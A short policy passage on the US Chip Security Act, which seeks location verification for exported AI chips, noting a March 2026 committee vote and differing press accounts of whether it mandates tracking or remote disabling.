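US lawmakers have concentrated on where chips go. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act required exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, but reports of its contents differ. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it doesn't force companies to add location tracking or remote disabling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional committee's press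 release, says it mandates location verification.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which still has to pass. On either account of its contents, the bill is about detecting smuggled chips, and a chip that complied with it could run indefinitely.
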